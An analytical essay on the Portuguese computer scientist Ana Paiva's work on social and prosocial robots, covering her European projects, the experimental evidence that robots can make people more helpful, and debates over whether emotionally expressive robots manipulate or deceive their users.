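# Ana Paiva on the ethics and human-centred design of social robots

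## Who is Ana Paiva, and how is her work tied to European human-centred AI?

Ana Paiva is a Portuguese computer scientist who builds robots and virtual characters that interact socially with people. She is a full professor of artificial intelligence at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the University of Lisbon's engineering school, and a senior researcher at INESC-ID, a Lisbon computing research institute. She was Portugal's Secretary of State for Science from April 2024 to June 2025. Her best-known idea is prosocial computing, her term for computing that supports and promotes actions that benefit others but require some sacrifice from the person acting. Much of her research had European funding, and in the same years European funders adopted the aim of human-centred AI, which sounds much like her own. It is harder to establish whether she influenced their programme or it influenced her.

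Suppose a child loses a board game to a small robot. The opponent is a social robot, a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze and other social signals. If the opponent were a cartoon character on a tablet, it would not be a robot, but it would still be a socially interactive agent, the wider term for robots and virtual characters that communicate with people in human-like social ways. Either opponent is also an affective agent if it recognises, models or displays emotion, for example by registering the child's slumped shoulders or showing a sad face.

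Then the robot has to reply. It has just won, so a cheer would suit its own situation, while "Bad luck, that was close" would suit the child's. In this field, empathy means a response that fits another's situation better than one's own, and researchers distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding the other's view) from affective empathy (feeling with them). The robot in this example doesn't need to feel anything. European research and policy also aim for human-centred AI, meaning AI that supports people, respects their rights and stays under their control. Here that would include making sure the parents know what the camera records and can switch the robot off.

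### From learner models to social robots

Paiva came to robots through educational software. After two engineering degrees at IST, she completed a doctorate at Lancaster University in England in 1996. Ciência Vitae, the Portuguese register of researchers' CVs, gives the thesis title as "Dynamic User and Learner Modeling". A learner model is a program's running estimate of what a student knows and gets wrong. Paiva's list of her lectures in *Outreach* shows her subject widening from there. She lectured on learner models in 1995 and 1996, on empathy in "synthetic educational agents" in 2003, on groups of humans and robots in 2017, and on "Prosocial Robots: a vision" in 2019.

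In 2000 Paiva founded the research group at INESC-ID now called GAIPS, the Group on AI for People and Society, and she led it for about two decades. She later held a guest professorship in Sweden under the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), divided between Örebro and Umeå universities. Paiva, in *Prof. Ana Paiva*, dates the professorship from 2022 to 2024, but WASP (2023), in a notice published that August, gives her start date as January 2023. The notice is probably right because it was published closer to the event.

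Ana Paiva was Secretary of State from 5 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, according to the Portuguese Government's page *Ana Paiva*. She then returned to research. According to her Academia das Ciências de Lisboa profile, *Ana Paiva*, she now works on responsible AI with applications in science, health and education, and the Academy elected her a corresponding member on 26 June 2026. Rui Prada now coordinates GAIPS.

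### What she thinks a social machine must be able to do

Paiva made her clearest general statement in a July 2022 keynote in Vienna at IJCAI-ECAI, a joint meeting of the main international and European AI conferences. The account below is based on AIhub's *#IJCAI invited talk* (2022), a summary by the site's editor, Lucy Smith, so most of the wording is Smith's.

Paiva divided social ability into three parts. Social understanding is the capacity to perceive others, exhibit theory of mind (working out what somebody else believes or wants) and respond appropriately. Interpersonal skill covers communicating, establishing relationships and adapting to other people. AIhub prints "intrapersonal" here, but this is almost certainly a slip, since every ability under that heading concerns other people. Social responsibility is the capability to act towards one's social surroundings, follow norms and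 choose morally appropriate actions. Her definition of artificial social intelligence applies all of this to machines. It includes reading social signals, taking part in interactions, behaving suitably, forming relations, adapting, and the capability to "exhibit social responsibility".

Paiva, who describes herself as an engineer who likes to build things, asked how to turn the definition into a design. Her answer has three stages: social perception, social modelling and decision making, and social acting. In the kitchen example, the robot's camera and microphone pick up the slump and the silence. The robot then uses its model to link them to a third defeat in a row and to choose among options such as another round, an easier game or stopping for the night. Finally, it speaks with a matching tone and gaze. One of her robots was a pupil that children taught to write. The team built its social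 behaviour with FAtiMA, a toolkit from her own laboratory for making autonomous characters that can evoke empathic responses.

Paiva's definition makes responsibility part of a machine's social competence. A robot that read the child's disappointment perfectly and used it to keep her playing past bedtime would do very well on understanding and interpersonal skill, but it would still be a poor social machine by this definition. Her definition therefore rules out the more familiar approach of building a capable system first and then constraining it with rules. Her motive, as quoted by WASP, is a concern that growing dependence on decisions made by AI could "undermine our social values or sense of responsibility towards others".

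The definition makes responsibility part of the builder's job, but it doesn't specify whose norms to follow. Engineers can measure how often a camera misreads a face, but they have no such error rate for what is "morally appropriate", and none of the three design stages is set aside for it. It presumably belongs in the middle stage, modelling and decision making, where the programmer would have to settle questions on which parents, teachers and whole countries disagree.

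### The European projects

Nine of the fourteen project entries in Paiva's Ciência Vitae CV list the European Commission or the European Union as funder. The table shows the main European links, drawn from that CV, her biographies, and GAIPS's *Ongoing Projects*, which also lists finished work.

| Link | Dates | Subject | Her documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICTEC | early 2000s | FearNot!, software to reduce bullying in schools | Her group's project |
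| HUMAINE | mid-2000s | Network on systems that register, model or influence emotion | Her group's project |
| LIREC | 2008–2012 | Companions capable of long-term relationships with people | Principal investigator at INESC-ID |
| EMOTE | 2012–2016 | Embodied tutors that interact empathically with learners | Principal investigator at INESC-ID |
| ANIMATAS | 2018–2022 | Training network in social robotics and virtual agents | Principal investigator at INESC-ID |
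| HumanE AI | 2019 | Research plan for human-centred AI | One of 14 named contributors |
| HumanE-AI-Net | from 2020 | Network of centres for human-centred AI | Her group's project |
| TAILOR | from 2020 | Scientific foundations for trustworthy AI | Her group's project |
| EMPOWER | 2022–2025 | Digital education for children with neurodevelopmental conditions | Principal investigator at INESC-ID |
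| EurAI (European Association for Artificial Intelligence) | fellow 2019, board 2022 | Association of AI researchers | Fellow, elected board member |
| ELLIS (European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems) | by 2024 | Network of machine-learning researchers | Fellow |
| Hybrid Intelligence Centre | not stated | Dutch centre for research on people and AI working together | Advisory board member |

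"Principal investigator at INESC-ID" means that Paiva led the Lisbon institute's share of a project, not the whole consortium. The evidence for her role in HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR is weaker, because GAIPS lists these projects but her CV does not.

HumanE-AI-Net is Paiva's most direct link to European "human-centred" AI. *Making artificial intelligence human-centric*, on the European Commission's project database CORDIS, describes a network of 59 participants and a German coordinator that aimed to develop AI that enhances people's abilities "while respecting human autonomy and self-determination". The planning document behind the network is more specific. In *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan*, Crowley and Lukowicz (2019) divided the field into five areas of research: learning systems that people can follow and guide, perception of people and their surroundings, collaboration between people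 and machines, the effects on society when many AI systems act at once, and law and ethics. Under the plan, users must be able to understand what drives an interaction and must keep final control over it, and compliance with European values should be "a core research problem, and not simply a boundary condition".

That last demand is close to what Paiva did three years later in Vienna, when she made responsibility part of competence. Other passages in Crowley and Lukowicz are also close to her work. One, on social interaction, gives the example of a health system that should know not to recommend a walk just as the family is sitting down to dinner. Another sets the goal of AI that cooperates with people and "if necessary helps them to learn how to cooperate", which describes prosocial computing without using the term. These similarities are evidence of common ground, but not that Paiva wrote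 the passages. The plan does not assign passages to individual contributors, and thirteen other people contributed, several of them with interests close to hers.

The plan and Paiva's keynote also differ on responsibility. In the plan, it falls largely on people: those affected by a system's decisions must be able to contest them, and those who put the system on the market must be liable. In the keynote, responsibility is a quality of the machine's own conduct. One can hold both views, since the keynote's is about how a robot should behave and the plan's is about who is accountable when it behaves badly. But giving users final control over an interaction is in tension with building a machine to make them more generous.

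The projects' influence on Paiva is better documented than her influence on them. *A Roadmap for Collaborative and Social Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Umeå University's announcement of a talk she gave that August, says that some of her international projects "influenced her deeply" and shaped her idea of what social AI should be.

There is much less evidence that she shaped policy. Grants and fellowships show that reviewers and colleagues think well of her work, but not that it influenced policy. The 2019 plan comes closest, because it proposed a direction for European research, but she was one of many contributors. Stronger evidence might be expected from her time in government. Paiva (2024), in *Message from Ana Paiva, Secretary of State for Science*, welcomed visitors to the national science summit, whose theme that year was health and well-being. In December 2024 the Portuguese Government's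 *Portugal participates in one of the first Artificial Intelligence factories in Europe* (2024) welcomed a decision by EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, to include Portugal in one of seven consortia setting up "AI factories". Her ministry was one of three behind the announcement. These documents are not enough to show that she brought her ideas about social machines into government.

### How near is general AI?

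Paiva gave an undated interview to Dinheiro Vivo, a Portuguese business publication, ahead of a conference at which she was to speak. The interview very likely predates her taking office in April 2024, because it introduces her as the coordinator of GAIPS and describes research on cyberbullying then under way. It may also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, since it uses chess as its example of machine skill and does not mention chatbots, but this is a guess.

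Paiva wanted to calm fears that machines would replace people. She told the interviewer, in Portuguese, that general human intelligence is very hard to reach and that "we are very far from that happening", because algorithms do only very specific things, though they do them very well. She said a machine can beat a chess master, but the human capacity to talk, walk, act, play, read and understand others was beyond machines.

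That reason no longer holds. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can converse, read, write software and prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Paiva gave no number of years, so there is no exact date by which to judge her forecast, but its assumption that each algorithm performs one task no longer describes the leading systems. She seems to accept this in *Social Artificial Intelligence*, a later statement, also undated but written with large language models in view, which grants that current AI performs "a wide range of tasks" and communicates naturally.

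Her doubt is now about the last item on the old list, understanding others. She argues there that current systems may give the illusion of being social while lacking the basic capabilities, and that it is dangerous to ignore this when people treat them as a doctor, a close friend or a romantic partner. This claim is narrower than the one in the interview and easier to defend. It is also slightly awkward for her, because in *about me* Paiva lists agents that "eventually, give the illusion of life" among her own research aims.

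### Whose words these are

By her own count, Paiva has published more than 300 papers, and nearly all of those in her CV have co-authors. She wrote the prize-winning 2018 paper *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents* with two co-authors, Santos and Santos, although Ciência Vitae lists it under her name alone.

Paiva has given more than a hundred keynotes and invited talks, which are recorded mostly as titles, abstracts and other people's summaries. A first-person abstract is good evidence of her own view. In the one for her March 2022 talk in ACM IUI's *Keynote Speakers*, she writes that machines "must now place the human at the centre". A summary like AIhub's is good evidence of a talk's outline but less reliable for its phrasing, as the "intrapersonal" slip shows. The Portuguese interviews mix quotation with journalists' paraphrase, and anyone reading them in English also relies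 on a translator. Her website is in her own voice, but its statements are short, mostly undated, and about what she hopes social machines will do. The evidence of what the machines did when people interacted with them is in the joint papers.

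## Why does she want robots to make people more helpful, and can they?

Paiva's case for prosocial computing comes mainly from the short paper she wrote with Fernando Santos and Francisco Santos in 2018. It is a proposal for a research field and contains no experiment. Paiva also makes the case in her own name. In *Pro-social Computing*, an undated page on her website, she writes that she is working towards a future in which autonomous agents "foster and support pro-social behaviour". She also adopts the paper's two guiding questions: what leads societies of people and machines to become more prosocial, and how to engineer robots and software that make people more altruistic and cooperative.

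### The argument

Paiva and colleagues begin with the worry that people may come to feel less responsible for one another as machines become more autonomous and seem more intelligent. They qualify this with "perhaps" and cite no study that tests it. Paiva was just as tentative when she expressed the same worry to WASP in 2023.

Their second step concerns how engineers model people. They write that the dominant model is *homo economicus*, a person who always chooses whatever brings the largest personal gain, and that engineers already use it in several methods for building autonomous machines. But real people give blood, donate to charity and offer their seats on the bus. They also cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. *Empathy and Prosociality in Social Agents*, a handbook chapter by Paiva, Correia and colleagues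 (2021), cites a meta-analysis in which players cooperated 47.4% of the time on average. The 2018 argument is that if people already have this tendency, engineers should build machines that bring it out.

The complaint about *homo economicus* is weaker than it looks. An agent that maximises a score need not be selfish, because its designers can include other people's welfare in the score. The 2021 chapter points to a formula from psychology that would let an agent weigh the recipient's benefit alongside its own. The disagreement is therefore about what machines should maximise. The fact that people often help also doesn't show that a machine can make them help more. The 2018 paper treats that as a matter for research and ends each of its three example cases with a short list of open questions.

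The 2018 definition of prosocial computing requires the helper to give something up. The 2021 chapter also counts comforting someone, which may take almost no sacrifice, but the help must be voluntary. A robot that locked the door until you gave to charity would therefore raise donations without making anyone more prosocial.

### What to judge a social robot by

In the chapter, Paiva and colleagues ask why anyone should encourage emotional ties to machines. Their first answer is that people who feel warmly towards a device are more satisfied with it and keep using it, which helps it to sell. They don't reject this answer, but they also argue that socially interactive agents "should not only be social, but also be prosocial", and that designers should consider how the agents affect people's wellbeing and conduct towards others.

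Suppose each resident of a shared student flat chats with a robot for forty minutes a day. Judged on engagement alone, the robot would be a success. By Paiva's standard, it would also matter whether the residents were happier and had started helping each other, for example by doing each other's washing-up.

The authors expect the two to go together because helping seems to be good for the helper. They cite studies in which people who spent money on others became happier, and others in which volunteers reported being healthier and happier than non-volunteers. The volunteering result is only a correlation, and healthier people may volunteer more.

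A harder problem is that both aims require the same features. A robot needs a warm voice and a well-timed look of concern whether its maker wants it to sell subscriptions or to get people to do the washing-up. Inspecting the robot will not reveal which aim it serves, so someone has to measure what people do after interacting with it.

### Where a machine might make a difference

The first of the 2018 paper's three cases is the bystander effect, in which people become less willing to help in an emergency as the number of witnesses grows. The paper uses the textbook example, the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, but acknowledges controversy over what the witnesses did. It gives the standard explanations: people fear looking foolish if no help was needed, take everybody else's inaction as a guide, and feel that any blame will be shared. A robot could make matters worse if people treat it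 as one more onlooker or assume that it has already called an ambulance. It could also prompt others to help by going to the injured person first. The paper leaves open which of these would happen. Paiva's group later addressed the bystander problem in software against cyberbullying.

The second case uses the ultimatum game to examine fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if not, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people react to unfair offers with anger and disgust. Most proposers offer something fair, partly because they can expect to be punished if they don't. The authors ask whether this still works when a machine makes the offer. People may excuse the machine, as they do in the British comedy sketch where a clerk refuses every request with "Computer says no".

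Large groups also need to cooperate on problems such as climate change, vaccination and the overuse of antibiotics. Everyone gains if enough people make an effort, but each person is tempted to leave it to others. The authors' boldest suggestion is that a small minority of carefully designed agents could tip a whole population towards cooperation.

### How one stubborn cooperator can shift a group

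The simplest such agent cooperates whatever others do. In the 2021 chapter, Paiva and colleagues call these agents resilient and suggest that a few of them could bring a group to critical mass, or that people could copy them.

In an invented example of critical mass, five players share a project that succeeds if at least three of them contribute. If it succeeds, every player receives 10, including those who did nothing. Contributing costs 3, which is not refunded if the project fails. Your contribution changes the outcome only when exactly two of the other four contribute, since otherwise the project succeeds or fails regardless of what you do. Contributing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of being decisive is above 0.3, the point at which the expected gain equals the cost (0.3 × 10 = 3).

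In a reluctant group, each of the other four people contributes with probability 0.2. The chance that exactly two do so is 6 × 0.2² × 0.8², or 0.154. Contributing therefore gains you 1.54 on average and costs 3, so you keep your money. If a robot that always contributes replaces one of the four, your contribution is decisive when exactly one of the remaining three people contributes, which has probability 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or 0.384. Your average gain rises to 3.84, which is more than the cost of 3, so you are better off contributing.

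In a more willing group, where each person contributes with probability 0.6, the robot has the opposite effect. It lowers your chance of being decisive from 0.346 to 0.288. Your average gain from contributing falls from 3.46 to 2.88, just below the cost, so you do better by relying on the robot and the others to contribute.

Contributing is the better choice at probabilities between about 0.34 and 0.66 without the robot, and between about 0.13 and 0.59 with it. The robot makes it much easier to get a reluctant group to start contributing, but it lowers the level of generosity the group can sustain. If people settle at the top of each range, the project succeeds about 81% of the time with the robot and 78% without. But Paiva wants people to become more helpful, and in the willing group they become slightly less so.

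People also free-ride on machines in tasks other than arithmetic. *Toward Promoting Prosocial Interactions between Humans with Autonomous Agents* (Hu, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted a machine partner as much as a human one, yet took more advantage of its kindness.

A robot with a memory is harder to exploit. The chapter's standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. One mistake can set off a long run of retaliation, but the authors hope that a robot able to convey its real intentions could stop this. They also imagine agents that track and share people's reputations, and agents that signal cooperation before a game starts, for example by smiling, though a cheat can learn to smile too.

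On copying, the chapter cited experiments in which one person's cooperation influenced people up to three steps away (a friend of a friend of a friend). It described whether cooperation spreads from machines to people in the same way as an open question.

### What the experiments found

*Towards prosocial design* (Oliveira, Arriaga and colleagues, 2021), a review that Paiva co-authored, covered 23 experiments published between 2000 and May 2020, with at least 1,524 participants, or roughly 66 per study. Twelve studies (52%) reported positive effects on prosocial behaviour, six (26%) mixed results and five (22%) no effect. These counts don't show how large the effects were. The review's conclusions are also inconsistent, since one of its summary points is that robots and virtual agents "are effective", while the abstract mentions only "potential promise".

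Whom people helped matters more for Paiva's argument. Most of the studies tried to get people to help the robot or virtual agent itself, whereas she hopes that people who hold a door for a delivery robot, for example, will then hold doors for each other. The 2021 chapter does include an example of this wider effect, an experiment in which people who received a hug from a robot gave more money to charity.

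In *Exploring Prosociality in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), Correia, Mascarenhas and others in Paiva's group sat 70 employees of an energy company, one at a time, at a touch screen with two robotic heads. The participant and the two robots played as a band making five albums. From the second album on, each player chose between improving an instrument, which helped the band, and improving marketing, which raised that player's own income from a hit. One robot always chose the instrument and the other always chose marketing. The researchers had secretly fixed the dice so that half the participants won and half lost.

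People rated the prosocial robot as warmer than the selfish one (4.2 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale) and felt less discomfort with it. Their other judgements depended heavily on whether they had won. Of the 35 losers, 34 wanted the prosocial robot as a future partner. Only 21 of the 35 winners did, a preference too weak to rule out chance, and winners didn't rate it as significantly more competent either. People seem to forgive a selfish teammate as long as the team is doing well.

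The losers' answers also bear on the 2018 question of whether people will excuse machines. They did not excuse the selfish robot, rating its strategy at 5.4 as a cause of the defeat and their own at 3.3. Yet across the whole experiment, 41 of the 70 participants had chosen marketing at least twice in four decisions, and only 8 had always chosen the instrument. This may be a small case of what Paiva fears, people shifting responsibility onto a machine, although the robot had in fact been the most selfish player. The experiment also had no human teammates for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have blamed a person any less.

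Because of the same gap, the experiment can't answer the main question of whether a prosocial robot makes people more prosocial. Every participant played with one prosocial and one selfish robot, and nobody played without robots. The results do show what people thought of a prosocial robot.

A year later, in *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, Correia, Gomes and colleagues (2020) asked whether a physical body matters. They compared 70 people who had played with the robots in person with 41 who played online, where the teammates had no bodies and communicated through speech bubbles. The 70 are almost certainly the 2019 participants, since the setting and many of the averages are identical. People identified more with the team when the robots had bodies (3.9 against 2.9 out of 7), but they did not cooperate more, averaging 2.40 times out of four with the physical robots and 2.44 without them.

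People also saw less difference in competence between the selfish and prosocial agents when the agents had bodies. The selfish agent seemed more competent as a robot than as a speech bubble (3.9 against 3.4), while the prosocial agent seemed less competent as a robot (4.8 against 6.3). Correia and colleagues conclude that a robot's social manner may partly mask its selfishness. This is plausible, but a researcher explained the rules in person to the robot group, while the speech-bubble group read an online tutorial. In addition, 48 of the 89 people recruited online failed the attention checks.

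Independent researchers have since come closer to a proper test. Hu and colleagues, three of whom worked for a Honda research institute, recruited 401 Americans for an online game of collecting tokens in a maze of rooms. Sometimes a player became trapped, and only the other player could let them out. Rescuing someone earned nothing and took time away from collecting. Some participants were rescued by a robot in each of the first two rounds and then, in rounds three and four, met a trapped player whom they believed to be human. Between 67% and 74% of them went to the rescue, compared with 34% to 37% of participants in the same rounds whom nobody had rescued. Help from a "human" player worked about as well as help from a robot.

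This is the best evidence here that a robot's kindness can reach a third party, though it isn't conclusive. The "human" was a replay of earlier players' movements, the robot was an icon on a screen, and the whole session took about 14 minutes. Learning how a rescue worked may also explain the result. The instructions didn't mention that players could be trapped or freed, so players the robot rescued saw how it was done, while the comparison group had to find out for themselves. Of those who gave reasons for not helping, 55 said they hadn't noticed the problem and 22 that they hadn't known they could help. The researchers removed 45 such people who had never helped anyone, and the pattern held. That is reassuring, but the remaining players still hadn't all had the same chance to learn how to help. A better control group would watch a rescue demonstrated before the game, without being helped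 themselves.

If the robot mostly taught people that help was possible, that would still be useful, though a more modest achievement than making them kinder. Many people walk past trouble because they haven't noticed it, and a robot could point it out.

Other recent work still focuses on people helping the machine. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 244 people label images with a chatbot that got the first 12 right and the last 8 wrong, then apologised. People offered the chatbot more comfort and were more willing to help it when it had a human-like identity and expressed emotion. Empathy for the chatbot accounted for part of the effect. The experiment didn't test whether that empathy extended to other people.

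Robots can change how people act within a game, and sometimes how they act towards someone they take to be a person. But none of these four experiments measured behaviour after the session, so Paiva's larger hope, a lasting change in how people treat each other, remains untested in this work.

### Who chooses the goal?

In the slides for their 2019 conference talk, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues asked why anyone wouldn't create prosocial robots. They answered that robots "will always somehow reflect the interests of" a developer, an owner, a company or a government. They used this as a reason to study selfish robots, and the 2020 paper has a similar warning about agents that carry out their owners' selfish intentions. But the point applies equally to robots that their makers call prosocial.

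An office robot could encourage staff to stay late and help an overloaded colleague. This seems to count as prosocial, because the help is voluntary, takes up the helper's evening, and benefits someone else. But it also saves the employer from hiring another person, so people may disagree about whether the robot is encouraging kindness or unpaid overtime.

The experiments avoid this difficulty because their designers decide in advance which choice is the good one. In the band game, the rules define improving the instrument as cooperation. Outside a game, cooperation within a group can be bad for everybody else. Companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate at their customers' expense. The 2018 definition addresses this by requiring benefit to "the society" as well as to others, but then somebody has to judge what benefits society.

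The 2021 chapter mentions the psychologist Paul Bloom's objection that empathy is biased and may push people towards parochialism and racism. Paiva and her co-authors want agents that encourage people to help outsiders too. Yet a robot that works by arousing sympathy for the person in front of it could easily make people less willing to help outsiders.

In 2018, Paiva and colleagues expected their prosocial agents to face rivals built to serve "the interests of just a few", such as bots that spread misinformation. They proposed to study how prosocial agents could keep adapting and prevail. This assumes that everyone can tell the two kinds apart, but the makers of the rival bots may well describe their own work as prosocial. The chapter's safeguards, which include transparency and a right to opt out, limit how a robot may influence people but not the goals it may pursue in doing so.

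The objection is weakest when the people a robot influences have chosen the goal themselves, as flatmates might with a robot that reminds them to do the washing-up. It is strongest for the large problems that Paiva and her co-authors care about, such as mask-wearing in a pandemic, climate action and sharing to reduce inequality, where citizens disagree about how much they should be asked to sacrifice.

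## When does a robot that works on people's emotions manipulate or deceive them?

Suppose flatmates agree that everyone should do more washing-up. Their kitchen robot could remind them whose turn it is. It could also droop its head and sigh at the dirty plates, which might work better, but a company could use the same sigh to sell subscriptions. Paiva's research can't easily avoid this problem, because her field studies such effects. *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* (Paiva, Leite and colleagues, 2017) surveys both agents that simulate empathy and agents whose design leads people to respond as if they were in the agent's situation.

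The robot manipulates the flatmates if it gets them to do something by bypassing their judgement. It deceives them if it leaves them with a false belief. Emotional deception occurs when people come to believe that a machine has feelings or concern that it lacks, whether or not anyone intends this. A robot can manipulate without deceiving. For example, a charity's robot could announce that it feels nothing and still raise money by making sad eyes at the right moment. A robot can also deceive without manipulating, as when a robot pet convinces a confused man that it is alive but doesn't steer him towards anything.

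### From an event to a sad face

FAtiMA, the toolkit from Paiva's laboratory, shows how an affective agent produces such a display. *FAtiMA Toolkit* (Mascarenhas, Guimarães and colleagues, 2021) traces it back to FearNot!, anti-bullying software in which children role-played with virtual characters. According to *An Accessible Toolkit for the Creation of Socio-Emotional Agents* (Guimarães, Mascarenhas and colleagues), FAtiMA's model of emotion rests on OCC theory, named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins, in which emotions come from appraisals. An event pleases or upsets you depending on your goals, and you approve or disapprove of somebody's action depending on your standards. A program can make such appraisals without feeling anything.

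Suppose a child has just lost a third board game to a robot. An agent of this kind records the result in its knowledge base, which stores what it treats as true, and then appraises it. An empathic agent has to appraise the result from the child's side as well as its own. In one model that Paiva and colleagues describe in their 2021 handbook chapter, the agent does this by applying its own beliefs and goals to the child's situation, as if it had lost the game itself, and the appraisal produces disappointment.

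In the same model, the agent then adjusts the strength of the emotion according to its mood and personality, its similarity to the other person and its bond with them, so it might show a favourite playmate a much sadder face than it would show a stranger. Finally the agent responds with its face, its words or an action. If the child cheers up, that is a new event, which the agent can use when choosing what to do next time.

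Designers can change the agent's goal from "the child feels better" to "the child keeps playing" and leave everything else the same, including the sad face and soft voice. Paiva and colleagues acknowledge that agents meant to promote prosocial behaviour "can be tuned to trigger harmful behaviours".

The chapter also distinguishes agents that respond to someone else's trouble from agents that evoke empathy because they are in trouble themselves. The difference matters for manipulation. If the kitchen robot points out that Marta has washed up four nights running and looks exhausted, the flatmates feel sorry for someone who is really tired, and they can decide what to do with that true information. A sigh from the robot has the same goal but is harder to defend, because it makes them feel sorry for a machine that doesn't mind dirty plates.

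### The safeguards

Paiva and colleagues set out their safeguards in one paragraph near the end of the chapter. They worry first that people may not want technology to influence them, and cite Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, published in 2014. The researchers changed the mix of positive and negative posts that nearly 700,000 users saw, without asking them individually, and the users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction. Paiva and colleagues mention the ethical debate that followed but don't discuss it.

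The paper calls for high standards of transparency and attention to privacy, for ethics boards to guide experiments closely, and for users to be free to opt out. Because someone could retune the agents to do harm, it also calls for built-in mechanisms that limit the technology's influence. The paragraph with these recommendations doesn't explain how they would work.

Ethics boards, the most familiar of these safeguards, mainly oversee research. They can stop a university from running a careless experiment, but a company selling a finished robot may never have to consult one. Limits on a robot's influence would help against accidents, but whoever can retune the robot can probably remove the limits too. They would protect people from a dishonest maker only if someone else controlled them.

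Empathy conflicts with privacy, because a robot has to watch a person to respond well to them and remember what worked to adapt to them. A robot that forgot everything each night would be more private, but it wouldn't remember that a flatmate was grieving or which jokes it had already told them.

### Does a nudge survive disclosure?

A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option. Transparency presumably means telling people about the nudge, and it is unclear whether the nudge would still work if they knew.

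Whether an emotional nudge is manipulative or deceptive probably depends on the nudge. During the Covid pandemic, Paiva and colleagues suggested that agents could encourage people to wear masks by stressing the collective benefit or by arousing concern for those at risk. Both appeals could still work if the agent disclosed their purpose, since the benefit and the vulnerable people are real. The robot's sigh over the dirty plates is less likely to work once explained. If the robot added, "I sigh because it makes you more likely to wash up," some flatmates would leave the plates where they were.

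Knowing that a robot is a machine may not stop people from becoming attached to it. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) cites studies in which people became attached to robot vacuum cleaners and remote-controlled bomb-disposal robots, even though the operators of a bomb-disposal robot know it is a machine. Sharkey and Sharkey, computer scientists at the University of Sheffield, also discuss a proposal to have a robot continually remind users that it is a machine without emotions. They doubt this would prevent attachment, and they worry it could spoil the comfort some patients get from a robot pet.

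Transparency may not protect people from the nudge, since they may respond to the sigh just as strongly after learning what it is for. If they stop responding, the nudge depended on their not knowing. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same robot and the same request, and telling only one group what the sigh is for. The chapter's paragraph on safeguards cites no such experiment.

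Disclosure has another use, which is to let people object or switch the robot off. But then they need a way to refuse it.

### Opting out of a shared room

Torras, a roboticist in Barcelona, describes three ways to design a nudge in *Ethics of Social Robotics*. Users can choose it in advance (opt in), as when someone on a diet sets a robot to distract him between meals. They can change a default setting (opt out), or they can be unable to escape the nudge, as with an alarm that nobody can disable. She thinks people should also be able to deal only with humans if they prefer, but admits this is hard to arrange. She also argues that robots can nudge more strongly than phones or watches, because they can follow a person around and their physical presence is more persuasive.

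Suppose one of the flatmates, Tom, opts out. The robot can stop talking to him, but he still hears it sigh at the others, and its camera still captures him making toast. It also affects him through the others. In the five-player project described earlier, a robot that always contributed changed what was worth doing for everyone in the group, including anyone who didn't want to deal with robots.

Opting out would be even harder with the reputation-sharing agents that Paiva and colleagues imagine, which might show an angry face to someone with a bad reputation. Under one rule they discuss, stern-judging, you earn a good reputation by helping people with good reputations or refusing to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing anything else. If Tom opts out, his flatmates will notice and may assume he has something to hide. In a shared kitchen, an opt-out would probably have to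 be collective to work, such as a vote on whether to keep the robot or an agreement to switch it off at certain hours.

Opting in gives better consent, but it may weaken the programme. Torras reports an example from Borenstein and Arkin, very close to prosocial computing, in which a robot reads its owner's diary and suggests volunteering for an adult literacy campaign when the owner has a free evening. The people who would choose such a robot are probably fairly generous already, and the people it could change most would not buy it.

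### Is a robot's sad face a lie?

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody meant it to. Others, such as Sorell and Draper, say that deception requires someone to create a false belief on purpose. On their view Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy for older people, deceives no one, because its makers never tried to pass it off as a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey look instead at the person who holds the false belief. A viceroy butterfly doesn't intend to deceive birds, but they leave it alone because it looks like a monarch, which they know is inedible. Toymakers didn't design baby dolls to fool people with dementia, yet some patients try to feed the dolls and give up their own beds for them. So someone who believes that a robot cares about them is deceived, because current robots can't care about anyone.

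The two authors accept that such deception can entertain people or relieve distress, and they judge it by its likely effects rather than concluding that all of it is wrong. One danger is that people come to prefer the robot to human company, or that relatives visit less because the robot seems to be meeting the person's needs. Another is that people overestimate what the robot understands. They might leave a child in the care of a robot that seems to understand the child, even though it couldn't tell whether the child was using scissors for a craft project or about to put them in a toaster.

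Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, summarises van Wynsberghe's related charge that a robot can't truly reciprocate, so a relationship based on its apparent reciprocity rests on deception. This matters for Paiva because she and her co-authors want agents that return cooperation. The charge seems too strong in a game, since a tit-for-tat robot does return what it receives. It is more convincing if the robot's owner takes this for friendship.

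Danaher gives the most developed reply in *Robot Betrayal*. He separates signals that suggest an inner state the robot lacks ("superficial state deception") from signals that hide one it has ("hidden state deception"). The sad face belongs to the first kind, which Danaher argues usually isn't deception at all, because we can't observe anyone else's feelings directly and judge whether a partner loves us by what they do. He also doesn't think biology should outweigh behaviour. Some people who lack much of the usual brain tissue behave normally, and we don't treat their feelings as fake. If a robot behaved consistently and completely as if it cared, we would be entitled to treat its care as genuine. Danaher calls this view ethical behaviourism and presents it as a claim about what counts as evidence of feelings, leaving open what feelings are.

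Danaher's argument is weaker for the robots we have. We can't look inside a partner's mind, but an engineer can read the rule that produced the robot's sad face. Danaher could answer that nobody knows which inner workings rule out feeling. Even so, few social robots would pass his own test, which requires them to behave as if they cared. A robot that looks crushed when a child loses a board game but doesn't react when she falls off her chair would fail it.

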